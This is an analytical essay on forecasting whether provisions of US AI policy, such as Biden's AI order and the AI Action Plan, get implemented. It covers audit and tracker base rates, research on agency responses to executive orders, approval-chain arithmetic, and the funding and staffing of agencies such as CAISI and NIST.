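| GAO, June 2024 | Selected requirements of Biden's AI order | Yes | Yes | Internal | 13 of 13 (100%) |
| Stanford HAI, October 2024 | Large agencies that published a compliance plan or a statement of no AI use | Yes | Yes | Public | 30 of 35 (86%) |
| GAO, March 2024 | Central bodies' tasks under the cybersecurity order | Yes | Not used to select | Internal | 49 of 54 (91%) |
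| GAO, August 2023 | Agencies that reached the required level of event logging | Yes | Yes | Internal | 3 of 23 (13%) |
| Wilson Center, August 2026 | Recommendations of the AI Action Plan | No | No | Public | 7 of 103 (7%) |

### Why the rates differ

The Action Plan, in the last row, is the only non-binding document in the table and also the only one with no deadlines, so these counts cannot separate the effect of being non-binding from the effect of having no deadlines. Not all of the binding documents were carried out well either, as the missed deadlines in the AI in Government Act show.

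The evidence that a deadline alone makes a requirement more likely to be met is weak. Agencies verifiably met 5 of the 11 requirements with deadlines in the 2019 order (45%) and 4 of the 12 without (33%). With so few cases, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

Much of the gap between Biden's AI order and the Action Plan depends on whether unfinished work counts. If only finished work counts, the order scores 52% after three months and the plan 7% after thirteen. Including work in progress raises those scores to 90% and 68%. Agencies had therefore started on most of the plan's recommendations, although nothing obliged them to, but had finished very few. The plan's completion rate is low partly because the Wilson Center scored each bullet as a whole, even when it contained more than one task.

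Measured implementation rates also depend on reviewers' access to information. GAO can ask an agency for its documents, and it did not need an "unverifiable" category in its reviews of the two Biden orders. Outside reviewers could not determine whether agencies had carried out 58% of the requirements in the 2022 count or 32% of the recommendations in the Action Plan. But GAO also chose easier provisions to review. It left out roughly half of those in the cybersecurity order and considered only 13 of the 150 requirements in Biden's AI order. Auditors and outsiders have never scored the same set of provisions, so I can't say how much of GAO's higher rates comes from access and how much from selection.

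Stanford HAI checked the White House's claims of completed tasks one by one and could confirm 52% of them at 90 days and 71% at 180 days. Some of the unconfirmed claims were probably true, particularly those about security work. But a government that reports on its own progress will tend to count a task as complete when it has only made a credible start.

The lowest rates for binding directives mostly come from requirements that many agencies had to meet separately. OMB issued its 2020 memo on regulating AI, but only 12% of agencies followed it with a plan. It also issued its logging memo, but only 13% of agencies reached the standard, which required new equipment and skilled people. The 2024 compliance plans are the exception, at 86%, but agencies only had to write a plan, and the count covers large agencies with more staff to do it.

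How long agencies have had explains less about how much of an order they carry out than one might expect. Lawrence and colleagues found that 39% of the 2019 order had been carried out after almost four years, while agencies had verifiably completed 71% of the dated tasks in Biden's AI order within six months. More time does help individual provisions get implemented, as the late outputs from OPM and OMB show.

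### Which rate suits which forecast

If a President has ordered a particular agency to produce something by a set date, I would start with about a 70% chance that the agency does it, which is the 180-day rate for Biden's AI order. That figure already allows for outsiders missing some of the work. I would start at 90% instead if the task is to issue guidance or set up a body and whoever resolves the question can see internal documents.

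An undated recommendation in a non-binding strategy needs a much lower starting estimate. The 7% from the Action Plan is right for whether an agency will complete everything in a bullet within about a year, but too low for a provision that consists of one task. If every bullet contained two tasks, and agencies had finished one of them in half of the 54 partially implemented bullets, they would have completed 41 of 206 tasks overall, or 20%. Both assumptions are guesses, but the result is not far from the 33% for undated requirements in the 2019 order, which agencies had much longer to carry out. For a two-year question, I would start between 20% and 33%, and go higher if a department can satisfy the provision by publishing a document.

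The Action Plan's 68% is the best available figure for predicting only whether an agency will take some visible step. It is easy to misuse, because a request for comments would count as a visible step but might lead to nothing.

Forecasts about whether agencies across government will change their practices should start from the rows that count agencies. Those rates range from 12% for posting a plan for regulating AI and 13% for a demanding technical standard to 53% for publishing an inventory. The 86% rate for compliance plans applies only to large agencies, and only to paperwork that OMB is actively following up on.

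Sometimes the only count available is a government's own. British ministers are responsible for the 50 recommendations in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, so any tally they publish belongs with the White House's claims, not with the independent checks in the table. Based on Biden's order, a forecaster should expect outsiders to be able to confirm between half and three-quarters of the actions a government calls complete. That share could be lower for a plan without deadlines, because ministers have more freedom to decide what counts as complete.

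## Who is told to act: named owners, willing agencies and the number of agreements needed

A base rate gives every provision of the same type the same starting probability, even though the White House may assign one to an agency that has wanted the work for years and another to no agency at all. Political science research that began long before governments had AI strategies suggests that agencies are more likely to act when the President names them, but it is much less clear that being named is what makes them act.

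### Kennedy's count of responses to executive orders

Joshua Kennedy, a political scientist, compiled data on executive orders from 1989 to 2011 to see how often agencies acted on them. His article *"Do This! Do That!" and Nothing Will Happen* (2014) traces the orders through ten government agencies. (The title comes from Harry Truman, who predicted that Dwight Eisenhower would give orders as President as he had in the army, and that nothing would happen.)

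Kennedy counted a response only if an agency published a final rule or regulation that directly acknowledged the order as part of its authority. A final rule has the force of law, and an agency normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments before issuing one. On this measure, the baseline probability that an agency implements a given order is slightly under 2.5%. The probability is much higher if the President names the agency or asks for a formal rule:

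| | President does not ask for a rule | President asks for a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agency not named | Just under 2.5% | About 35% |
| Agency named | About 8.5% | Over 67% |

So even when the President names an agency and asks it for a rule, there is nearly a one-in-three chance that no rule follows.

The table treats 2.5% as the probability for an order with neither feature because Kennedy's other figures fit together better that way, although the editors who introduced his own summary of the study presented it as the average for any order. A probability of 2.5% means odds of 1 to 39, and 8.5% means odds of about 1 to 11, so naming the agency multiplies the odds by about 3.6. Going from 35% to 67% multiplies them by about 3.8. Naming therefore has nearly the same effect on the odds in both columns, although it adds 6 percentage points in one and 32 in the other. A forecaster using this result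 should adjust the odds, because adding a fixed number of points would overstate the chances of provisions that are unlikely to be implemented anyway.

Kennedy also found that large departments with many specialised parts, such as Defense, were no less likely to respond to an order than simpler agencies. An agency's general political leaning made no noticeable difference either, so conservative agencies seemed as responsive to liberal presidents as to conservative ones. But in a separate model that included the agency head's ideology, agencies responded less often when the head's views were further from the President's.

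Agencies also responded less often when political appointees made up a larger share of their staff. This is surprising, because presidents appoint loyal people partly to gain more control. Kennedy suggests that such agencies may have less competent managers, an idea he takes from David Lewis's research on appointments. He calls this explanation "purely speculative" because he did not measure competence. His finding about appointees is therefore not evidence about the effect of good management.

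These results help only a little in comparing provisions within a single plan, because the same President has appointed most of the agency heads involved. They are more useful for comparing plans, or for asking what happens to an old provision under a new agency head.

### Why 2.5% is so low

The way Kennedy measures responsiveness explains most of this result. Many executive orders set up temporary advisory committees, which don't require a regulation, so an agency can do everything such an order requires and still count as unresponsive in the data.

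The data also seem to include many agencies that had no job to do, since Kennedy could compare named with unnamed agencies only by recording what both did. If so, a fisheries order that led to no Treasury rule would lower the rate, even though nobody expected the Treasury to issue one.

Kenneth Lowande, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, sorted orders by whether the text itself changes what the government does. About one in four domestic orders does not, he told Grossmann (2024) in *Will Trump have unilateral power or just pretend he does?* His example is Trump's order creating the 1776 Commission, which cited no statute, had a long rhetorical introduction and led to an unsigned report of about 30 pages. Trump's tariff proclamations on China were much shorter, cited the law that gave him the power, and described the policy change in the text. Lowande would expect documents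 like the proclamations to have more effect, but he said he could not tell a policymaker what proportion of executive actions agencies carry out.

For these reasons, the 2.5% can't be fairly compared with the AI trackers' counts. The trackers count any output that a provision calls for, and most AI provisions call for something other than a final rule, such as OMB's memo on regulating AI, NIST's guides or the agencies' inventories of their AI systems. Under Kennedy's measure, the 71% of Biden's AI order that outsiders confirmed at 180 days would probably fall to a few percent, even though the agencies had done the same work. A research programme such as the one in the interpretability provision would never count, however much money it paid out.

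The 1776 Commission shows how the trackers can err in the other direction, by overstating implementation. The commission produced a report, so a tracker would probably mark the order as implemented. Kennedy's measure is very strict about the form of the response, but it at least requires an agency to change a regulation.

His measure can also give the President too much credit. An agency may cite a recent order in a rule it was already going to issue, to strengthen its legal or political position. Kennedy would count that rule as a response, though the order may have changed nothing.

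### When the agency helped to draft the order

In *Implementing Executive Orders in the Administrative State*, Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025) examined 103 orders issued between 1988 and 2004. They again measured the response by whether an agency issued a final rule, but this time recorded where each order originated. They call an order centralised if the White House wrote it with little involvement from the agency that had to act. They also recorded how far each agency's structure insulates it from presidential control, for example by making its leaders hard to remove.

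Kennedy and Rudalevige found that centralisation, in which the White House writes orders without agencies' input, does little on its own to reduce compliance. But agencies that are well insulated from presidential control respond less than others to such orders. An agency that the President controls closely seems to comply whether or not anyone consulted it.

Agencies are also more likely to respond when a directive is specific and when they have the substantive capacity to comply, and less likely when they have enough influence to get away with refusing. The finding on specificity supports recording each provision's verb and required output, since "publish a guideline" leaves an agency much less discretion than "support the development of" a science.

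With 103 orders, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of centralisation. The orders were also binding, whereas a non-binding strategy gives even a closely controlled agency more room to do nothing. Consultation may therefore matter more for non-binding strategies, but nobody has tested this.

For the AI Action Plan, the results suggest checking whether an agency could resist. CAISI could not, since the Commerce Secretary was able to restructure and rename it, so lack of consultation is unlikely to have stopped it from acting. Capacity is a more serious concern, given its small budget. The Federal Trade Commission was designed to be more independent, so it is more worth finding out whether its officials helped shape the provision on its investigations.

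### What the agency gets out of it

A statistical study can show that some agencies respond more than others, but case histories better explain why. In *The Limits of Presidential Influence*, Kennedy (2017) followed three directives from origin to implementation, two on the environment and one on regulation generally. He interviewed officials who had worked on them, including Gale Norton, George W. Bush's first Interior Secretary. Kennedy points to instances in which presidents have to bargain within the executive branch, even though they are supposed to head it. In those cases, an agency's response probably depends partly on what it stands to gain or lose from the directive.

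One order in the article, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1988, was meant to make agencies consider whether their actions interfered with private property rights. An environmental regulator had little to gain from it, since the extra check could only make its rules harder to issue. Bush's 2004 order on cooperative conservation encouraged agencies to work with local people on managing land and wildlife. It offered a department such as Interior presidential support for work within its own mission.

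An agency may have a stake in a provision because it brings money or staff, confirms the agency's authority over a subject that a rival also wants, or helps officials do something they already believed in. Agencies' responses to the 2020 memo on regulating AI are consistent with this. The health department, which already regulated medical products containing AI, gave a detailed answer, while the Energy Department, which had little to regulate, had nothing to list.

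Officials' personal incentives matter too. Norton and Lynn Scarlett, her deputy, emphasised to Kennedy that senior career managers do much of the work to implement an order. These managers can be difficult to fire, but their superiors can transfer them. Scarlett described an especially obstinate official who ended up in a much less desirable location.

In the formal model in *Presidential directives in a resistant bureaucracy* (Acs, 2020), a directive's success depends on both appointees and career staff, but the President can dismiss only the appointees if it fails. He also cannot observe how much each contributed to the result, so he may be unable to tell a disloyal appointee from a loyal one whose staff stalled.

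In the model, the threat of removal is sometimes enough to get a directive carried out. The President therefore considers the risk of resistance when deciding whether to issue a directive, how ambitious to make it and which agencies to give it to. Acs applies the model to two directives in Bill Clinton's 1993 order on regulatory planning. Clinton aimed them at different agencies, and compliance has been uneven.

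The model is a reason to be careful when interpreting high implementation rates. A President who expects resistance may ask only for what agencies are willing to do, so the rate could be high even if he had little influence over them. Some of the easier requirements in Biden's AI order may have been requests of this kind.

### How many agreements a provision needs

Even an agency that wants to act usually needs others to agree. A clearance is a point at which a person or body must agree before an action can continue. In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) used clearances to explain the poor results of a federal programme meant to create jobs in Oakland, California. The review essay *The EDA in Oakland* summarises their diagnosis as "the complexity of joint action". Many participants had to give their approval and then keep to their agreements.

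If a provision needs *n* clearances, each body agrees with probability *p*, and the decisions are independent, the probability that all of them agree is *p*ⁿ. With five clearances and an 80% chance at each, this gives 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The provision will probably fail even though each body is likely to agree.

The probability of getting every clearance falls quickly as clearances are added. If each has an 80% chance, four clearances bring the probability below one half. At 90% it takes seven, and at 95% it takes 14. The model makes any success look surprising, which fits the phrase "Why It's Amazing that Federal Programs Work at All" in Pressman and Wildavsky's subtitle.

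Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, replied that a programme's supporters do not give up after one refusal. If each body has an 80% chance of agreeing each time it is asked, the chance that it refuses twice is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. With two tries at each of the five clearances in the example, the probability of success becomes 0.96⁵, or 82%. Bowen wrote that supporters can also bundle several clearances into one package, get early agreements that make later ones more likely, or cut the policy down so that it needs fewer approvals.

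The table shows how much the answer depends on these assumptions. The last three rows use illustrative figures to show the size of the effects.

| Assumption | Calculation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Five clearances, one try at each | 0.8⁵ | 33% |
| Two tries at each, equally likely to work | 0.96⁵ | 82% |
| Two tries, but the second works only 30% of the time | 0.86⁵ | 47% |
| Supporters bundle the five clearances into three | 0.8³ | 51% |
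| Each agreement makes the next more likely | 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98 | 57% |

The third row is important because a refusal is evidence about how a body will respond if asked again. A body that refused because its lawyers were busy may agree next month, but one that refused because it opposes the policy will probably refuse again, which removes most of the benefit of retrying. Bundling has a similar weakness, since a package can be harder to agree to than any single part of it.

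Trying again also takes time. Suppose supporters need five clearances in sequence, each request takes two months, and each has an 80% chance of success however often they have asked before. They can make six requests in a year, which gives them a 66% chance of getting all five clearances. In two years they can make 12, and success is almost certain. If refusals are never final, extra clearances mostly cause delay, so the same provision can have a modest probability of being implemented within one year and a very high one within two. OMB, for example, issued its memo on regulating AI more than a year late, so a question with a short deadline would have resolved as a failure.

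### When to use the arithmetic

Alexander (1989) reexamined Pressman and Wildavsky's model in *Improbable Implementation*, after Bowen's reply. He concluded that the probabilities had no empirical basis, that the supposed proof depended on its assumptions and computations, and that the model fits only one special case of implementation. He also suggested that success may require organisations to depend on each other, whereas the simple model treats them as independent.

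When the same pressure acts on every body that must agree, multiplying their average probabilities of agreeing makes the forecast too low. Suppose there is an even chance that the White House pushes hard for a provision, and each of five bodies agrees with probability 95% if it does and 65% if it doesn't. Each body's average probability is 80%, and multiplying that across the five gives a 33% chance that all agree, but the actual chance is about 44%.

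The original model fits best when supporters have one chance, each body decides for its own reasons, and any refusal is final. A provision that depends on several foreign governments signing an agreement at a particular summit comes close to this. Bowen's version fits when somebody keeps pressing for the provision, refusals are mostly about timing or detail, and the deadline leaves time for another attempt. It is a better match for a provision that belongs to a committed office inside one department. If the person pressing for the provision leaves, the forecaster should move back towards the single-try figure.

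A forecaster also has to count only the agreements the provision would fail without. The text may assign a provision to several agencies when one could carry it out alone. DARPA, for instance, could probably launch the interpretability programme even if one of its two partners pulled out. But a provision with one named owner may need agreement from others the text does not mention, such as lawyers, budget officials and companies.

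It can be hard to count the agreements a provision needs, as with the proposed mechanism for sharing information about suspicious DNA customers. OSTP has to call the talks, and the companies have to agree on what they may share and who will run the system, but not every company has to join. If there were five companies, each with an independent 50% chance of joining, there would be a 3% chance that all five joined and an 81% chance that at least two did. If only two joined, they could share some information, but a suspicious customer could go to one of the other three. The mechanism is therefore much more likely to be set up than to work well.

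Congress can hold hearings on executive orders even though it doesn't have to approve them. In *Participatory unilateralism*, Benn (2025) studied a random sample of 1,421 executive orders from 1970 to 2021, along with congressional hearings about such orders. Trained coders rated how much authority each order gave agencies and how much freedom the agencies had in using it. Congress held more hearings on orders that gave agencies more of both.

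An agency can carry on after a hearing, so a hearing does not count as a clearance. A hearing can even help the agency. In 2002 a Republican-controlled House subcommittee questioned officials about a coral reef task force that Clinton had created, and one Democratic member asked whether the requested budget was large enough and what laws might help. But officials who expect hostile questions may prefer to do less. Many provisions in AI strategies leave agencies a lot of freedom, so by analogy with Benn's finding, they may attract hearings if agencies put real effort into them.

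Counting clearances is more useful for comparing provisions than for calculating a probability from scratch. If two provisions are otherwise alike, the one that needs two more agreements from outside the lead agency should get a lower forecast. Alexander's criticism applies to anyone who claims to know that each agreement has an 80% chance of being reached.

### Does naming an owner cause follow-through?

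In Kennedy's results, the odds of action were almost four times as high when an agency was named. Naming an agency could plausibly cause such a difference, because officials then know that the job is theirs, the White House knows whom to call, and auditors know whom to blame. For example, the government never listed the agencies that had to write plans under the 2019 order, so many of them could have assumed that the instruction was meant for others.

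The rival explanation is that drafters name an owner when an agency already wants the task. That agency may propose the task, help to write the provision and make sure it is named as the owner. If no agency wants the task, drafters may leave the owner blank. Provisions with named owners would then be implemented more often even if naming an owner had no effect.

This could produce a large gap. Take 100 provisions, 50 of which some agency wants. Suppose that agencies carry out 60% of the wanted provisions and 10% of the others, whether or not the plan names an owner. If drafters name an owner for 80% of the wanted provisions and 30% of the others, the results are:

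| | Wanted | Not wanted | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner named | 40 | 15 | 25.5 of 55 (46%) |
| No owner named | 10 | 35 | 9.5 of 45 (21%) |

With these invented numbers, provisions with a named owner have more than twice the implementation rate of the others, and about 3.2 times the odds. Kennedy's figures imply a factor of 3.6 to 3.8, so selection alone could produce a gap of about the size he found.

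Agencies can choose some of their own tasks because they help formulate executive orders, as Benn notes, citing Rudalevige. An order that an agency largely wrote is formally the President's instruction, but it may be closer to a request for permission from the agency. Kennedy (2016), in *Who Do You Trust?*, argues that presidents also choose strategically which agencies to delegate to, much as Congress does. In Acs's model, too, the President picks a target partly according to how it is likely to respond.

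Kennedy and Rudalevige's results count against the most extreme version of this explanation, that agencies act only on what they asked for. If that were true, agencies should respond much less to orders the White House wrote without them, but there was little sign of this outside the well-insulated agencies. However, helping to draft an order is an imperfect measure of wanting it. An agency may join the drafting to weaken a proposal it dislikes, and it may welcome an order it had no part in writing.

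Selection can also make naming look less effective than it is. Drafters may name an agency because they expect it to avoid the task, and leave out the name when everyone already knows who will do the work.

The best way to separate these explanations would be to compare provisions that were equally welcome to the agencies before publication. Drafts, agency comments and earlier budget requests could show who proposed each one. Provisions that the White House imposed should be implemented more often with a named owner than without one if naming has an effect of its own, but equally rarely if selection explains everything.

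Researchers could also exclude provisions on which work had begun before the plan came out, such as the one on federal sites for data centres. If having a named owner still predicted success among the rest, that would be better evidence that naming an owner helps. Willingness could still explain the result, though, because an agency can want a task it has not begun.

Changes in who is responsible would be even more informative. Suppose the White House gave the Action Plan's provision on buying screened DNA, which has no named lead, to an agency that had not asked for it. If work began soon afterwards while similar provisions without an owner stayed idle, naming an owner would be the likely cause. A government could provide a larger test by requiring drafters to name an owner for every provision, including the unwanted ones they might otherwise leave blank. Researchers could then check whether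 unwanted provisions did better than in earlier plans.

Until somebody does this work, a named owner is more useful for predicting implementation than for bringing it about. A forecaster can use the association without knowing its cause, as long as drafters keep choosing owners in much the same way. Someone who wants a provision carried out needs to know how much naming an owner helps, and assigning a task to an agency that doesn't want it may achieve little.

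Even for prediction, Kennedy's factor is probably too large to apply to a strategy. His unnamed agencies included many that had nothing to do with the order, whereas somebody could still carry out a provision that has no lead in an AI plan. A factor of two seems a reasonable guess. Most provisions behind a base rate also already had an owner. By Stanford HAI's count, about two-thirds of the Action Plan's actions have an identified lead. If the overall rate for such a group is 25% and a lead doubles the odds, the rate is about 29% for provisions with a lead and 17% for those without. With a factor of 3.7, the rates would be 32% and 11%. In both cases, lacking an owner should lower the forecast by more than having one raises it.

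Direct evidence that an agency wants a task should count for more than the strategy naming that agency as the owner. The agency might have funded similar work, put the task in its own strategy or asked Congress for money to do it. A forecaster who has already raised the probability based on this evidence should add little for the named owner, since the drafters may have named the agency because it was willing.

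## Money and staff: how to tell whether a provision can be paid for

Even an agency that wants to carry out a provision needs money to do it. A strategy provides none, because federal agencies can spend only what Congress appropriates. The White House therefore left each agency to carry out its part of the AI Action Plan from its existing budget or ask Congress for more money.

### Permission and money

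An authorisation is a law that permits a programme to exist and may set a ceiling on its spending. An appropriation is a law that provides money. Different committees of Congress write these laws, and members can vote for a generous authorisation without taking money from anything else. Authorised sums are therefore a poor guide to how much money an agency will receive.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it until 2032. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Congress had appropriated at most $10 million for the current year. CAISI had operated since 2023 without a law of its own, since an agency can run an office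 for years on appropriations alone. An authorisation provides no money until Congress appropriates it.

The gap between authorised and appropriated money was much larger under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The act funded semiconductors directly, but for most of its science programmes it only authorised spending levels. For fiscal 2026 it authorised just under $18 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF). Congress appropriated about $8.8 billion, and the President then requested $4.0 billion for 2027, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

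An agency can also pay for a provision with money it already has. Within a broad research account, officials can usually choose which projects to fund. They have less freedom where Congress has attached a dollar amount to one activity. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* treats every such amount as a separate item, even if it appears only in a report accompanying the act. The committee expects a detailed justification with any request to move money between items. A dollar amount therefore makes it harder for an agency to take money from a programme or to add money to it.

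The exact wording of an appropriation also shows whether an amount is a minimum or a maximum. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* reports that for 2026, Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million of it to CAISI. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on CAISI and still follow the instruction.

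### Which agencies have room to choose

Congress funds DARPA by broad research area, and DARPA's managers choose the programmes within each area, so the agency could start AI Forge even though the Action Plan didn't specify an amount. The Energy Department has similar discretion. Its Office of Science received $8.25 billion for 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, and its national laboratories have further research funds that they direct themselves.

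NSF receives most of its research money in one account, but Congress usually adds instructions for particular programmes. NIST has much less money to move around. Its laboratories received $844 million for 2026, not counting projects picked by members of Congress, and only $56 million of that was for AI.

Congress funds OSTP, which coordinates the Action Plan, through a single account and generally lets it decide how much each activity gets. The account holds only about $8 million and supports an estimated 33 staff. OSTP can call a meeting of DNA companies or write a research plan, but it could not pay for a research programme. A provision that names OSTP as lead and needs substantial funding therefore depends on another agency's budget.

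### Four checks, in order

The federal fiscal year runs from October to September, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. Budget preparation starts long before the fiscal year does. The timeline in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows the administration working on the 2028 budget while Congress was still considering the 2027 budget.

| Check | Where to look | When it appears | Latest example |
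|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task have a budget line already? | The explanatory statement for the last appropriations act; tables in the agency's budget submission | When Congress passes the act, often months late | 2026 act signed 23 January 2026 |
| Does the next budget request name the task? | The agency's budget submission, on its own or its department's website | Early in the year or in spring | 2027 request sent 3 April 2026 |
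| Do the House and Senate bills fund it? | Bill texts and accompanying reports, on the committees' websites and govinfo.gov | From late spring, but the Senate may be much later | House bill 15 May 2026; Senate text 12 November 2026 |
| Is the agency filling posts? | Staff tables in the budget submission; federal job advertisements | Tables once a year; advertisements at any time | NIST's April 2026 submission lists 34 proposed posts by title |

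If a question about an Action Plan provision closes within a year of the plan's publication, the forecaster should mostly ask whether the agency already has the money, because new money may come too late. The White House's first budget request after publishing the plan, for 2027, reached Congress more than eight months later. In early December 2026 agencies were still running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws usually continue the previous year's spending and rarely allow new programmes.

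An existing budget line is usually better evidence of future funding than a request. For 2026, Congress gave the departments and agencies in the Commerce, Justice and science bill 22.5% more than the President had requested, but only 0.2% more than they had received in 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Smaller items can change more than the total. For 2027, the House committee kept funding unchanged at $175 million for a NIST manufacturing programme that the President wanted to abolish, but it cut funding for NIST's laboratories by 14%, slightly more than he had requested.

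A budget request is better evidence of what an administration wants than of what an agency will receive. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* proposes cutting the agency's total by 54%, and the only programme increase is $16 million for CAISI. Officials who protect one task while cutting nearly everything around it probably care about that task. But forecasters should not add the $16 million to CAISI's budget until Congress has provided it.

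The next step is to check the committees' bills, but their summaries are often not detailed enough to show a small office's funding. The summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no figure for CAISI. Readers can look for an amount that small in the explanatory statement, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted with the bill. AIP's *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026) is a public tracker that collects NIST's budget documents.

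Staffing comes last because an agency can have money and fail to use it. In 2025 Congress gave NIST $51 million for AI, but NIST committed only $38 million to salaries, contracts and grants, including any money left over from earlier years. It had 81 AI posts, but its staff worked only the equivalent of 67 full-time jobs. NIST planned to commit $70 million in 2026, more than that year's $56 million in new money, so much of the 2025 shortfall looks like delay. A delay can still mean that a provision misses a forecasting question's deadline.

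### Programmes that started without their own appropriation

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives academics and students computing power and data they could not otherwise afford. In 2020 Congress told NSF to set up a task force to study the idea, and NSF launched a pilot in 2024. Thirteen federal agencies and 28 private contributors have supplied the resources. The Wilson Center reports that the pilot has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students.

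Contributions let NSF start the NAIRR before Congress had written it into law. The House Science Committee approved a bill to do so in 2024 and another in June 2026, the second by 29 votes to none. But contributors can stop giving, and what they offer may not be what researchers need most. The Action Plan called for a sustainable NAIRR, which is harder to build from donations than a pilot. Forecasters should therefore give a programme funded this way a higher probability of launching than of continuing.

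Companies can also share the cost of a single project with the government. According to the House Science Committee, NSF is putting $75 million into the Allen Institute for AI's work building open AI models for science, and NVIDIA is providing another $77 million. A forecaster who looked only at federal spending would miss more than half of the budget.

The Genesis Mission is much larger. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, and put the Department of Energy in charge. By October 2026 it had 297 projects, including 12 new awards worth $159 million in total, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The department did this in less than a year, without waiting for Congress to pass a budget for the mission.

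IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* traces how the Department of Energy funded the mission. The department awarded $320 million to build a shared computing and data platform and offered another $294 million for research teams. Most of this money came from its regular appropriations or from the laboratories' own research funds. The rest came from the 2025 tax and spending law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill, which gave the department $150 million for civilian AI in science and $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency. Even if the department had put all $265 million into the two funding rounds, it would still have needed $349 million, or 57% of the total, from other sources.

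The count of 297 projects probably overstates how much new work the order caused, because the laboratories were already doing much of the research behind the mission's 26 challenges. The Biden administration had proposed a similar programme when the department also had a large research budget, but that programme never got beyond planning. Money that an agency can redirect makes a programme possible, but somebody senior still has to decide to redirect it.

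*U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that overall federal research funding is set to decline in 2027, so some of the $5 billion may displace other research. For the mission's next stage, the administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing, which would support the mission and build supercomputers. IFP reports that the House had signalled it would not include the money. The House bill raises the Office of Science's budget to $8.53 billion, so the department could continue the research projects even if it cannot build everything it wants.

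### CAISI's money and staff

Many of the Action Plan's safety provisions depend on CAISI, which has never had much money. The Biden administration created it under NIST's existing powers. In 2024 the House Science Committee passed a bill to authorise a similar centre, but in June 2026 it was still working on a legal basis for CAISI. In the meantime the Commerce Secretary gave the office a broad list of jobs, including testing American and foreign models, coordinating other agencies' tests and making agreements with AI companies.

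For 2027, NIST proposed to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $27 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of AI systems and $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations. NIST's starting figure of $11 million is slightly above the $10 million ceiling for 2026, perhaps because it includes an adjustment for inflation. Gates and Szakal give the new total as $28 million, which may count that adjustment twice.

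NIST also estimated that, with the increase, CAISI would publish eight rapid evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027, rising to 12 a year by 2029. Without it, CAISI would publish four, rising to five. CAISI's current budget is therefore enough for a provision that asks it to publish some evaluations, but probably not for one that requires it to keep up with every important model.

The 34 proposed posts include five AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cybersecurity, at salaries of about $144,000 to $169,000. AI companies pay such people far more. NIST assumed that the posts would provide only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year, because filling them would take time. Salaries make up less than a quarter of the increase, and much of the rest would go to research contracts, equipment and other services.

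CAISI can draw on more resources than its budget shows. Companies give it access to their models, outside research groups share private tests, and a task force it leads brings in experts from the Energy Department, the National Security Agency and elsewhere. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory also does AI work that counts towards the Action Plan, such as evaluating tools for detecting deepfakes. A forecaster should check which part of NIST is responsible for a provision before using CAISI's budget to predict whether it will be implemented.

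Recent news about CAISI's staffing is worse than you would expect from NIST's request for the 34 posts. In April 2026, the month of the request, CAISI's new director lost the job within days of being hired. The next director resigned after a few months. ABC News reports that the head of NIST was also acting director of CAISI in November and that other staff had left. Nobody has publicly blamed the budget for CAISI's halt in publishing, and more money may not reverse it.

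### Provisions that need almost no money

One objection to all these checks is that many provisions are cheap. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) counted more than 25 Action Plan actions that name it, and showed how it was answering several of them with ordinary office work. The cheap kinds of task are:

- **Asking for information.** CAISI's request for views on the security of AI agents drew about 400 submissions.
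- **Holding meetings.** The plan recommends meetings at least twice a year to share lessons on evaluating AI. NIST matched this to a series of webinars, one of which had over 1,700 registrants.
- **Writing guidance with existing staff.** CAISI had released draft guidelines on automated evaluations for public comment.
- **Editing a document.** The plan recommends removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's risk framework.

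For low-cost tasks, a missing budget line should hardly change the forecast, but low cost does not guarantee completion. Eight months after the plan came out, NIST still listed the revised risk framework as future work, even though the recommended revision was mostly to delete passages. The Wilson Center also found no sign of the mechanism for sharing information about suspicious buyers of DNA, although OSTP could have convened the companies at very little cost.

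Cheap provisions still use staff time, which can run out before money does. OSTP had 24 full-time equivalents in 2025, the year it published the plan and began coordinating dozens of agencies' work on it. A meeting or consultation may cost little but still be delayed for months because no one is free to organise it. For a cheap provision, a named official or a scheduled date is therefore a more useful sign of implementation than an appropriation.

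Some provisions are cheap to start but expensive to carry out. NIST's approach to secure AI data centres began with a workshop and a comparison of existing standards, but a data-centre operator that later adopted the resulting standard might have to rebuild part of its facility. The budget check should match the stage being forecast, since NIST needs little money to issue a standard even if companies must spend a great deal to use it.

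### How well money predicts implementation

The Wilson Center found that progress was slower where agencies needed appropriations, which fits the view that a lack of money stops provisions. But costly provisions also tend to need contractors, construction and agreement from other bodies, so they might lag even with full funding. The Energy Department, for instance, has offered about $1.9 billion for electricity grid upgrades, but the auditors found no evidence yet of new transmission capacity.

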